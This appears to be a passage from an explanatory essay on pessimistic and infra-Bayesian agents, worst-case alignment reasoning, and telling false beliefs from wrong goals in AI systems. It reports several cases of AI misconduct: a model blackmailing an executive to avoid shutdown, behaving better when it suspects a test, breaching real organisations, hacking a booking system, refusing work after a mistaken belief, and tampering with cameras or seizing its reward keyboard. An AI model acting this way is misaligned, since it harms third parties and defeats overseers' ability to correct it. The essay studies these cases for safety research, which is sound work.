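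The theory replaces a single probability distribution with a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of distributions (convex means that it contains every mixture of its members). The agent chooses the action whose expected reward is highest under the worst distribution in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with bets on balls drawn from an urn. If the agent knows only that the chance of red is between 30% and 70%, it will pay up to $30 for a ticket that wins $100 on red, and the same for one that wins $100 on any other colour. It would pay nearly $100 for the two together because one of them must win, so no single probability of red explains all three prices.

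Updating such beliefs needs care, because an agent that simply updates each distribution may abandon its plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A ball is drawn, and the agent bets on red or blue. It wins 1 point if the ball is the colour it bet on or yellow. Blue wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while the probability for red could be as low as 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on blue. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply updated each distribution, it would switch to red, because there might be no blue balls.

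The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this reversal. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains, the agent keeps, for each distribution, the value it would have received in the cases that the observation excluded. If b is the probability of blue, yellow had probability 2/3 − b, and that amount stays in the total. Red is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which can be as low as 1/3, while blue is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

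### Why this does not assume that everything is hostile

In infra-Bayesian learning, each hypothesis describes only part of the environment, and the agent assumes the worst only about the rest. The business partner in the earlier example cheats on 20% of days when the agent trusts him and on 60% when it guards against him. The agent could not learn this because it considered only fixed rates of cheating. It could also consider the hypothesis "when I trust him, the chance that he cheats is at most 25%", which is true but leaves open his reasons and what he does when the agent guards. Under this hypothesis, trusting is worth at least 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points, compared with 2 for guarding. An agent that assumed a hostile partner would expect −10 from trusting him and would always guard.

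Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define regret for this kind of learner as

R_T = T · V* − (expected total reward over T rounds)

Here V* is the highest worst-case value of any action under the true hypothesis. In the example it is 5 points, so an agent that always trusts and earns 6 has negative regret. This benchmark is lower than in ordinary bandit problems because it does not require the agent to exploit everything the hypothesis leaves unspecified. If several hypotheses are true, a learner with low regret under all of them must do nearly as well as the highest V* among them.

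The learner in that paper is also optimistic about which hypothesis is true. In a simplified version, it repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and enlarges the region when a new average falls outside it. It then picks the action whose worst reward within the region is highest. Because the region starts small, the learner becomes more pessimistic only after it observes an average outside the region. It never has to learn about harm that an adversary could do but never does. This is a good way to avoid needless caution in a bandit problem, but it would be dangerous wherever the learner might not recover from one bad trial.

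### Results so far

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to problems with several steps. In one class of these problems, a hypothesis specifies one recommended action in each state, sets a minimum for that action's average result, and leaves the results of the other actions unspecified.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published a result on computing time for problems in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Over T rounds, the regret of their simplified learner grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), and that of their full version roughly in proportion to √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The full version's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But several small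 generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one of their tests, the agent chooses between two arms that give 1 point with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also sometimes loses 1,000 points. Judging from the regret figures, this happens on 1% of pulls, and each run has 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case, whereas the ordinary Bayesian agents in the table start with a fixed belief about whether it is risky.

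| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, belief 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, belief 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, belief 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Pessimism protected the agent when its belief was badly wrong but gave it no advantage when its belief was correct. In the mostly safe setting, a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times. Avoiding rare disasters does not make up for this loss. A Bayesian agent that pulled the trap arm 100 times in every risky world would have a regret of 960 in those worlds, but this would add only 9.6 points to its average regret if 1% of worlds were risky.

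In another test, the researchers told the agents only that one arm gives a reward with probability 0.3 to 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4 to 0.8, and that both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, even if the first keeps giving more rewards, because an adversary could be making the first look attractive. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would make the same choice. Their program handles only small problems without lasting states, so it does not yet show how the theory would work in the complex environments it is meant for.

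### Worst-case thinking by the designer

A designer can also assume the worst when judging a training method, without building pessimism into the agent. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano describes looking for training methods that would never produce an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. One such story is enough to reject the method, even if the story is unlikely.

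An AI might choose plans by predicting what cameras will show and asking people to rate the predicted videos. In Christiano's failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras in a way people cannot detect, so that the videos look better than any real future. A failure story has to be consistent with known facts. Christiano dropped one version of another story because it required a computer to simulate in full detail a world containing that same computer. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%.

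Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that researchers often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. If an AI is working against its overseers, they have to worry even if only one possible action in a million is harmful, because the AI will search for it. Training, by contrast, does not search for dangerous systems, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the systems it could produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. A hostile ghost differs from a random one in the same way.

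A third reason for assuming the worst case does not depend on how likely that case is. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. The encryption program itself does not need to estimate whether anyone is listening. A designer who reasons this way would also look for accounts of pessimistic agents failing, and there are several.

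### Paralysis and the choice of models

If an agent considers enough bad possibilities, every useful action may look too dangerous. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their safety theorem also applies equally to harmless and harmful events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster may also avoid a new kind of repair.

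Cohen and colleagues address this with a mentor. The agent learns from the mentor's actions and eventually does at least as well, but the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. The result for the pessimistic imitator is firmer, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help, added up over all time, have a finite total. If that total were 1, the imitator would ask at most 10,000 times in a million steps on average, but the total can be much larger. Some caution would also remain after the agent had learned. Cohen and colleagues expect an agent tied to human behaviour to perform only somewhat better than people.

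The mentor also limits how safe the agent can be. If the mentor causes a disaster, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it, because the event now has a precedent. Cohen and Hutter's guarantees also fail if the true environment is missing from the list of models. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are easier to get right because they can be vague, but at least one still has to be true. If the first arm in Aryal and colleagues' example can pay with probability 0.9, their agent will still never choose it. A wider interval is more likely to contain the truth, but it lowers the result the agent can guarantee.

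### When the reward is wrong

An agent can be very pessimistic about how much reward it will get and still pursue the wrong thing. Suppose an operator rates an agent by typing a number on a keyboard. The agent might learn that it can get the highest reward by taking over the keyboard, which is known as wireheading. Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism can help if the agent also considers a model in which reward measures how satisfied the operator really is. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

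| Action | Reward is the typed number, 90% | Reward is real satisfaction, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the keyboard | 1 | 0.05 |
| Do the work | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the typed-number model and takes over the keyboard. With β = 0.95, it considers both models and does the work. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument, and the argument holds only if some model in the set matches what the operator wants.

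The theorem about unprecedented events gives some protection even when no model does. Taking over the keyboard for the first time is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not do it. But the theorem does not protect against harm that is already routine, because such harm has a precedent. If a news site rewards an agent for clicks and the site's human editors already favour misleading headlines, pessimism will not stop the agent from writing more of them.

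Other researchers apply worst-case reasoning to the meaning of the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a separate AI that checks another system's actions before they happen. This guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of several plausible interpretations of a safety rule. If the probability is too high, the guardrail raises a warning that can block the action. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the checked system only makes predictions, and its training never rewards it for their consequences. The system's safety still depends mainly on whether the guardrail is good enough.

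### When pessimism removes restraint

Pessimism makes an agent careful only if the agent expects careful actions to turn out better than reckless ones. An agent that expects to lose whatever it does has no such reason to be careful. In trappedClassic, for example, Pac-Man ran into a ghost to save a single point.

Suppose the server agent's set of models includes one in which all reward ends now, whatever the agent does. Waiting and wiping every disk then both have a worst-case value of 0, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer waiting. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor in this situation, but only because of the separate rule for Y = 0. Aryal and colleagues' agent has no mentor and chooses at random when worst-case values are equal.

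The rule for Y = 0 also depends on an exact tie. If the worst-case value is 0.001 for wiping the disks and 0 for waiting, the agent prefers to wipe them. With the same range for Z as before and a value of 0.7 for following the mentor, it defers about 35% of the time and otherwise wipes the disks. The safety theorem covers this case if nobody has wiped the disks before and β is high enough, because the set then also contains a model in which wiping them ends all reward. Both actions then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent defers. This protection does not apply if someone has wiped the disks before.

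One remedy is to give the average some weight as well. Suppose waiting has an average value of 0.6 and wiping the disks 0.1. With 1% of the weight on the average and 99% on the worst case, waiting scores 0.006 and wiping the disks about 0.002, so the agent waits. But this change breaks the proof of the safety theorem, because the proof requires every action that would cause an unprecedented event to score exactly 0.

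## Telling a false belief from a wrong goal

A Pac-Man agent that runs into the nearest ghost may have the goal of scoring points but believe that it cannot escape, or its goal may be to die. In trappedClassic, the students who wrote the program can tell which by reading its scoring and its model of the ghosts in the code. A large neural network's goals and beliefs are not written out in code, so people who see an AI system do harm usually have to infer them from its behaviour and any reasoning it writes down.

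The remedy depends on whether the agent has a false belief or a wrong goal. An agent with a false belief does better once it has the facts, but an agent with a wrong goal can use the same facts to pursue that goal more effectively.

### One action, many explanations

Suppose Pac-Man believes that the second ghost will catch it with probability q if it tries to escape. Let G be the number of points by which it prefers winning to dying at once. An escape attempt gains G with probability 1 − q and otherwise loses 1 point by delaying death by a move. Running into the ghost is therefore the better choice whenever

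G < q / (1 − q)

| Believed chance of capture | Pac-Man rushes the ghost if G is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 99.95% | 1,999 |

The course's scoring sets G at 1,033, so a Pac-Man that maximizes points rushes only if it estimates that capture is almost certain. If its estimate is instead the true probability of about 50%, it rushes only if its goal gives winning very little value. Many combinations of belief and goal between these two lead to the same move.

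Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. Everything about the agent except its goal belongs to the planner, including its false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

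Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Observing more behaviour does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. An AI that tried to serve a person's goals without any assumption about the planner could not rule out a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

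We might hope to solve this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and they find several absurd pairs that are very short:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
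- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Describing any of these explanations takes little more than describing the policy π itself. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always chooses what is worst for that goal. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who seeks happiness from someone who seeks misery but always makes the worst choices for achieving it.

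The argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the sensible pair the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones, which they support by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. People still read each other's goals fairly well, so the two researchers conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

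### Experiments that separate belief from goal

One such assumption is that Pac-Man takes the best action according to its goal and beliefs. Under this assumption, a designer can compare the two explanations by changing the maze or the scoring.

If each move earned a point instead of losing one, dying on the first move would score −499 and dying on the second −498, so a Pac-Man that maximises its score would go west even if it still believed capture was certain. The designer could instead show Pac-Man evidence that the ghosts move at random. If Pac-Man then thinks there is even a 1% chance that the second ghost will turn away, trying to escape is worth 532 − 1034 × 0.99, or about −492, which beats −501. The designer could also remove the second ghost, because the other ghost is no faster than Pac-Man and cannot catch it from behind.

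| Change | Pac-Man wants points | Pac-Man wants to die at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each move earns a point | Goes west | Goes east |
| Evidence that the ghosts move at random | Goes west, if it can revise its model | Goes east |
| No second ghost | Goes west | Goes east |

No single row is conclusive. The minimax program would ignore evidence about the ghosts because its worst-case assumption is built in, so a fixed false belief can look like a wrong goal. Removing the ghost avoids this problem because the program does represent where the ghosts are. A Pac-Man that wants to die eventually but also likes points might go west when moves start to earn points. The mirror-image Pac-Man, which wants a low score and always picks what is worst for that goal, would behave like the points-seeker in every row, and only the assumption about rationality rules it out.

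An observer can combine the results with Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) · P(actions | goal, belief)

Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that Pac-Man wants points but believes capture is certain, and a 10% chance that it wants to die at once. Suppose also that under each explanation, Pac-Man makes the predicted move 95% of the time. The original rush leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged because it is equally likely under both explanations. If Pac-Man still goes east when moves earn points, the probability that it wants to die rises to 68%. If it goes east again with the second ghost gone, the probability rises to about 98%.

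Çağatan and Zhao ran a similar comparison with language models in a gridworld called Boat Race. The agent earns rewards for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps, which a hidden score measures. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 without a description of the task and 21.96 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a related model that reasons at length, scored 48.42 without being told. Stating the task closed a little over half of the gap between the two models. Poor navigation or continued pursuit of the arrow rewards could explain the rest, and this experiment cannot distinguish between them.

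Such experiments are weaker if the agent recognises them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for inferring goals usually assume that the agent's policy does not depend on how observers collect their data. If an agent behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, observing a finite amount of its behaviour may not be enough to identify its goal. For example, a Pac-Man that wanted to die could go west in every test if it knew that designers rewrite any Pac-Man that fails.

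### Inferring beliefs first and goals afterwards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that infers goals from behaviour. Its standard methods assume that the person being observed knows how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop this assumption and treat many apparent blunders as sensible actions based on a wrong model. They assume that a person in state s chooses action a with probability

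π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action according to the person's goal and the person's own beliefs about what will follow. Since Q depends on both, the researchers learn them one at a time:

1. They observe the person on tasks whose goals they already know.
2. They look for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable.
3. They use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

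The known tasks have to differ, because with a single task, a model in which every action leads straight to the target would fit anything the person did.

Reddy and colleagues tried the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the model of the game that best fitted their actions ran slower than the real one. A program then replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

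These results show that the fitted model was useful, but not that the players held those beliefs. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which probably makes landing easier whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may instead know the physics but be unable to plan with it quickly enough.

In a simulated grid world, learning beliefs and goals at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the researchers' method, which learns the beliefs first. Recent work still tends to avoid inferring both together. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the goals of several interacting agents, estimates their beliefs before their rewards and leaves joint inference to future work. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for joint inference but then assumes that the agent knows its environment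 perfectly, which excludes false beliefs.

Economists face the same problem when they try to recover people's preferences and expectations from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. If researchers assume that a tennis server wants to win the point, they can infer what the server believes about the opponent from the choice of serve. Conversely, if people know how their environment works, researchers can identify their rewards up to a constant by observing them in two environments that work differently. Both approaches require either the goal or the beliefs to be known already.

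Even when we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to tell everything it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to produce as many good outcomes as possible. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients, 40% of whom have a certain blood pressure reading. Hospitals then want to use it for patients taking a second drug, which gives all of them that reading. The table shows the share of good outcomes under two models of the world that the AI might have learned.

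| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

The models match on every combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome in ordinary patients, and differ only in what would happen to the other 60% of patients if the drug changed their blood pressure. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has unlimited records of its past decisions still cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues show that such records can sometimes rule out a choice, particularly if the new situation was common in the old data.

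### When an AI has the wrong model of people

An AI that learns what people want by watching them has to assume something about how they choose. Suppose an assistant trying to help the trapped Pac-Man correctly models the ghosts as moving at random and assumes that Pac-Man uses the same model. Using the inequality above with q = 50%, it concludes that Pac-Man prefers winning to dying at once by less than 1 point. In the next maze, it might steer Pac-Man into a ghost to save it some moves.

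Researchers in this field usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people are more likely to choose better actions. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows how this assumption can fail when a person looks only a few steps ahead. She walks to a small reward nearby because she does not see a larger one further away, and a robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that she values the two about equally. In simulations, using the wrong model of people's irrationality harmed the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did.

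In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate set out to find the exact conditions under which a wrong model of behaviour is harmless. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they asked whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward. This matters because, as they say, no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

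Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging one is that when actions are continuous, as in steering a car, they can always construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the AI's assumed model, but whose wishes the AI gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is artificial, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the AI observes.

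The encouraging result uses a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that the person's choices respond steadily to what they want, so that making chocolate more rewarding never leads a chocolate lover to switch to vanilla. If θ* describes the person's true reward and θ the inferred one, then

expected ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here D is the average difference between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, and c measures how sharply the person's choices distinguish one reward from another. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, and halving D halves this limit. In tests with simulated biases and data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

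The trapped Pac-Man does not meet the condition. If it is certain of capture, it rushes the ghost whether a win is worth 10 points or 10,000, so an observer cannot tell from its choice how much it values winning. This means c cannot be above zero, so the bound does not apply. A strong enough false belief can therefore hide a goal completely, even from an observer who knows about the belief.

People can also mislead an AI when they rate its work. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her AI safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) describes a user who asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed table and gives a thumbs up, which training treats as approval of what the AI did. Dragan recommends that an AI remain uncertain about people's goals,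 but adds that uncertainty does not correct feedback that is biased in a consistent direction.

An AI that has learned the wrong reward has a false belief if it treats that reward as an estimate of what people want, and better evidence can correct the estimate. If training has instead made the reward its fixed target, the AI has a wrong goal and may keep pursuing it even after learning that people want something else.

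### Three cases in language-model agents

Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether language models would accept being switched off. In one gridworld, a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down on its way to the goal, and the hidden score is high if the agent does not avoid or disable the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was safe to interrupt by this measure, with an average of 41.27, close to the estimated maximum of 40, while GPT-5-mini averaged −17.77.

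The model's written reasoning gives a different explanation. The model took the I for an item to collect, walked into it, and decided after the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up". It had no view on being switched off because it did not know the tile could do this. Researchers cannot predict from the high score whether the model would accept interruption if it knew, so they would have to tell it what the tile does and see whether it still walks there.

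In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model that handled e-mail at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This is evidence against the explanation that the model blackmailed him because it thought nobody could get hurt.

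The model behaved better when it suspected a test, but this gap is weaker evidence about its goals. Anthropic did not assign the belief at random, so those runs may have differed in other ways. What a model writes about its situation also may not be what determines its behaviour. The gap is consistent with a model that behaves better when it thinks people are watching, but also with one that notices something artificial in a scenario and stops playing its part. Researchers could test this by telling some copies that the company is real and others that it is invented, while keeping everything else the same.

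In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Such a breach could come from a model that mistakes real computers for part of the exercise, or from one that recognises them as real and continues. The misconfiguration makes the mistake plausible but does not prove that it happened. The most useful evidence would be what a model did after it saw signs that a target was real. A model with a false belief and an acceptable goal should stop or ask once it understands those signs.

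The blackmail study and the breaches call for different precautions. A designer who worries that a model behaves well only under observation will try to make tests look real. But a model that has seen many realistic tests may have more reason to think a real system is another test, and that false belief can lead the model to do harm even if its goals are good.

### Is a mistaken agent misaligned?

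In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano calls this AI aligned because it was trying to get what the user wanted and was wrong about which fruit that was. By the same reasoning, the minimax Pac-Man is aligned with a designer who wants points, even as it runs into the ghost.

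A definition based on behaviour counts only what the system does. The hidden scores in the gridworlds also measure only behaviour, so the Qwen model passes the interruption test even though it misunderstood the tile. The minimax Pac-Man fails by this definition because it loses games it could have won.

People who prefer the definition by intent can point out that it separates problems with different remedies and gives better predictions. If the Qwen model learns what the tile does, its safe behaviour may disappear, whereas a Pac-Man that wants points will play better once it learns how the ghosts move. The main objection is that nobody can observe what an agent is trying to do. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any claim about an agent's goal depends on an assumption about how the agent plans. If a company says after an accident that its system was aligned but mistaken, outsiders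 may be unable to check this, and the people who were harmed suffer the same loss whether or not it is true.

Much of this disagreement is about which question people should use the word to answer. An engineer choosing a repair needs to know whether the belief or the goal is wrong. A company deciding whether to release a system also has to count the harm from mistakes caused by false beliefs, whatever it calls them.

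### Will a model that does not know it is misaligned hide it?

Dragan argues that a model has a reason to hide its actions if it knows that people would object to its goal, because they would try to stop it. A model that sincerely thinks people want what it is doing has no such reason, and people will have many opportunities to notice the mistake and correct it. She assumes that developers train models to ask for oversight before consequential decisions.

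The argument works well for mistakes that people can repair. Suppose a mistaken agent does $10,000 of damage a day. If it works openly and staff stop it after one day, the damage is $10,000, compared with $3.65 million if it hides its actions for a year. But if its first action destroys the only copy of the company's records, working openly only lets staff see what happened. Dragan treats accidents as a separate threat and does not claim that this argument covers them.

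Asking for oversight could prevent an irreversible first mistake, but an agent that is confident and wrong about the stakes may not ask. Suppose an agent asks for permission whenever it expects an action to lose more than $1,000 on average. It is about to delete a database worth $1 million, and it is 99.99% sure that the database is a spare copy. It therefore estimates an expected loss of $100 and does not ask, even if the database is actually the only copy. If it were only 90% sure, it would estimate an expected loss of $100,000 and ask. Requiring permission for every deletion would avoid this problem but lead to many unnecessary requests.

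A false belief about the overseer can also make an agent resist correction. If it thinks an attacker has taken over its operator's account, refusing orders and keeping its plans secret may seem like what the real operator would want. The vending-machine agent that mistook a routine fee for a crime also refused to continue its work when reminded. It did not hide anything, but its mistake still made it harder to correct. Dragan's argument covers an agent that is wrong about what people want, but not one that is wrong about who is giving the orders.

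### Does greater capability cure false beliefs?

Dragan says her worries have changed as models have improved. About ten years ago, she feared that a robot told to clean a room would not know that people value the house of cards in it. Today, a language model asked about the house of cards will say that the person probably wants to keep it. She expects that a system clever enough to carry out an elaborate harmful plan would also know that people would object to it. Her main concern now is that developers don't know how to turn this knowledge into the model's goal. Asking the model what people want is unreliable because its answer to a moral question can change with the wording.

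The gridworld results give this view some support. In a test where the position of the lava changes, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −6.54 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct −54.67, and much smaller models did well after training. But GPT-5-mini, which averaged −34.12, shows that general knowledge is not enough. It correctly identified the L tiles as lava to avoid, but in one game it miscounted its column, concluded that it was below a gap, and walked into the lava.

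A false belief can also do more damage when an agent plans better, as happened when the minimax Pac-Man searched further ahead. KataGo was vulnerable to the ring attack despite its superhuman skill.

Some false beliefs also persist because the available data cannot correct them. Models A and B of the medical AI fit the records of ordinary patients equally well, so even a more intelligent system could not choose between them from these records alone. It might know enough biology to choose, or notice the gap in the records and ask a doctor. Otherwise it would have to try both treatments on patients who take the second drug, and some of them would receive the worse treatment.
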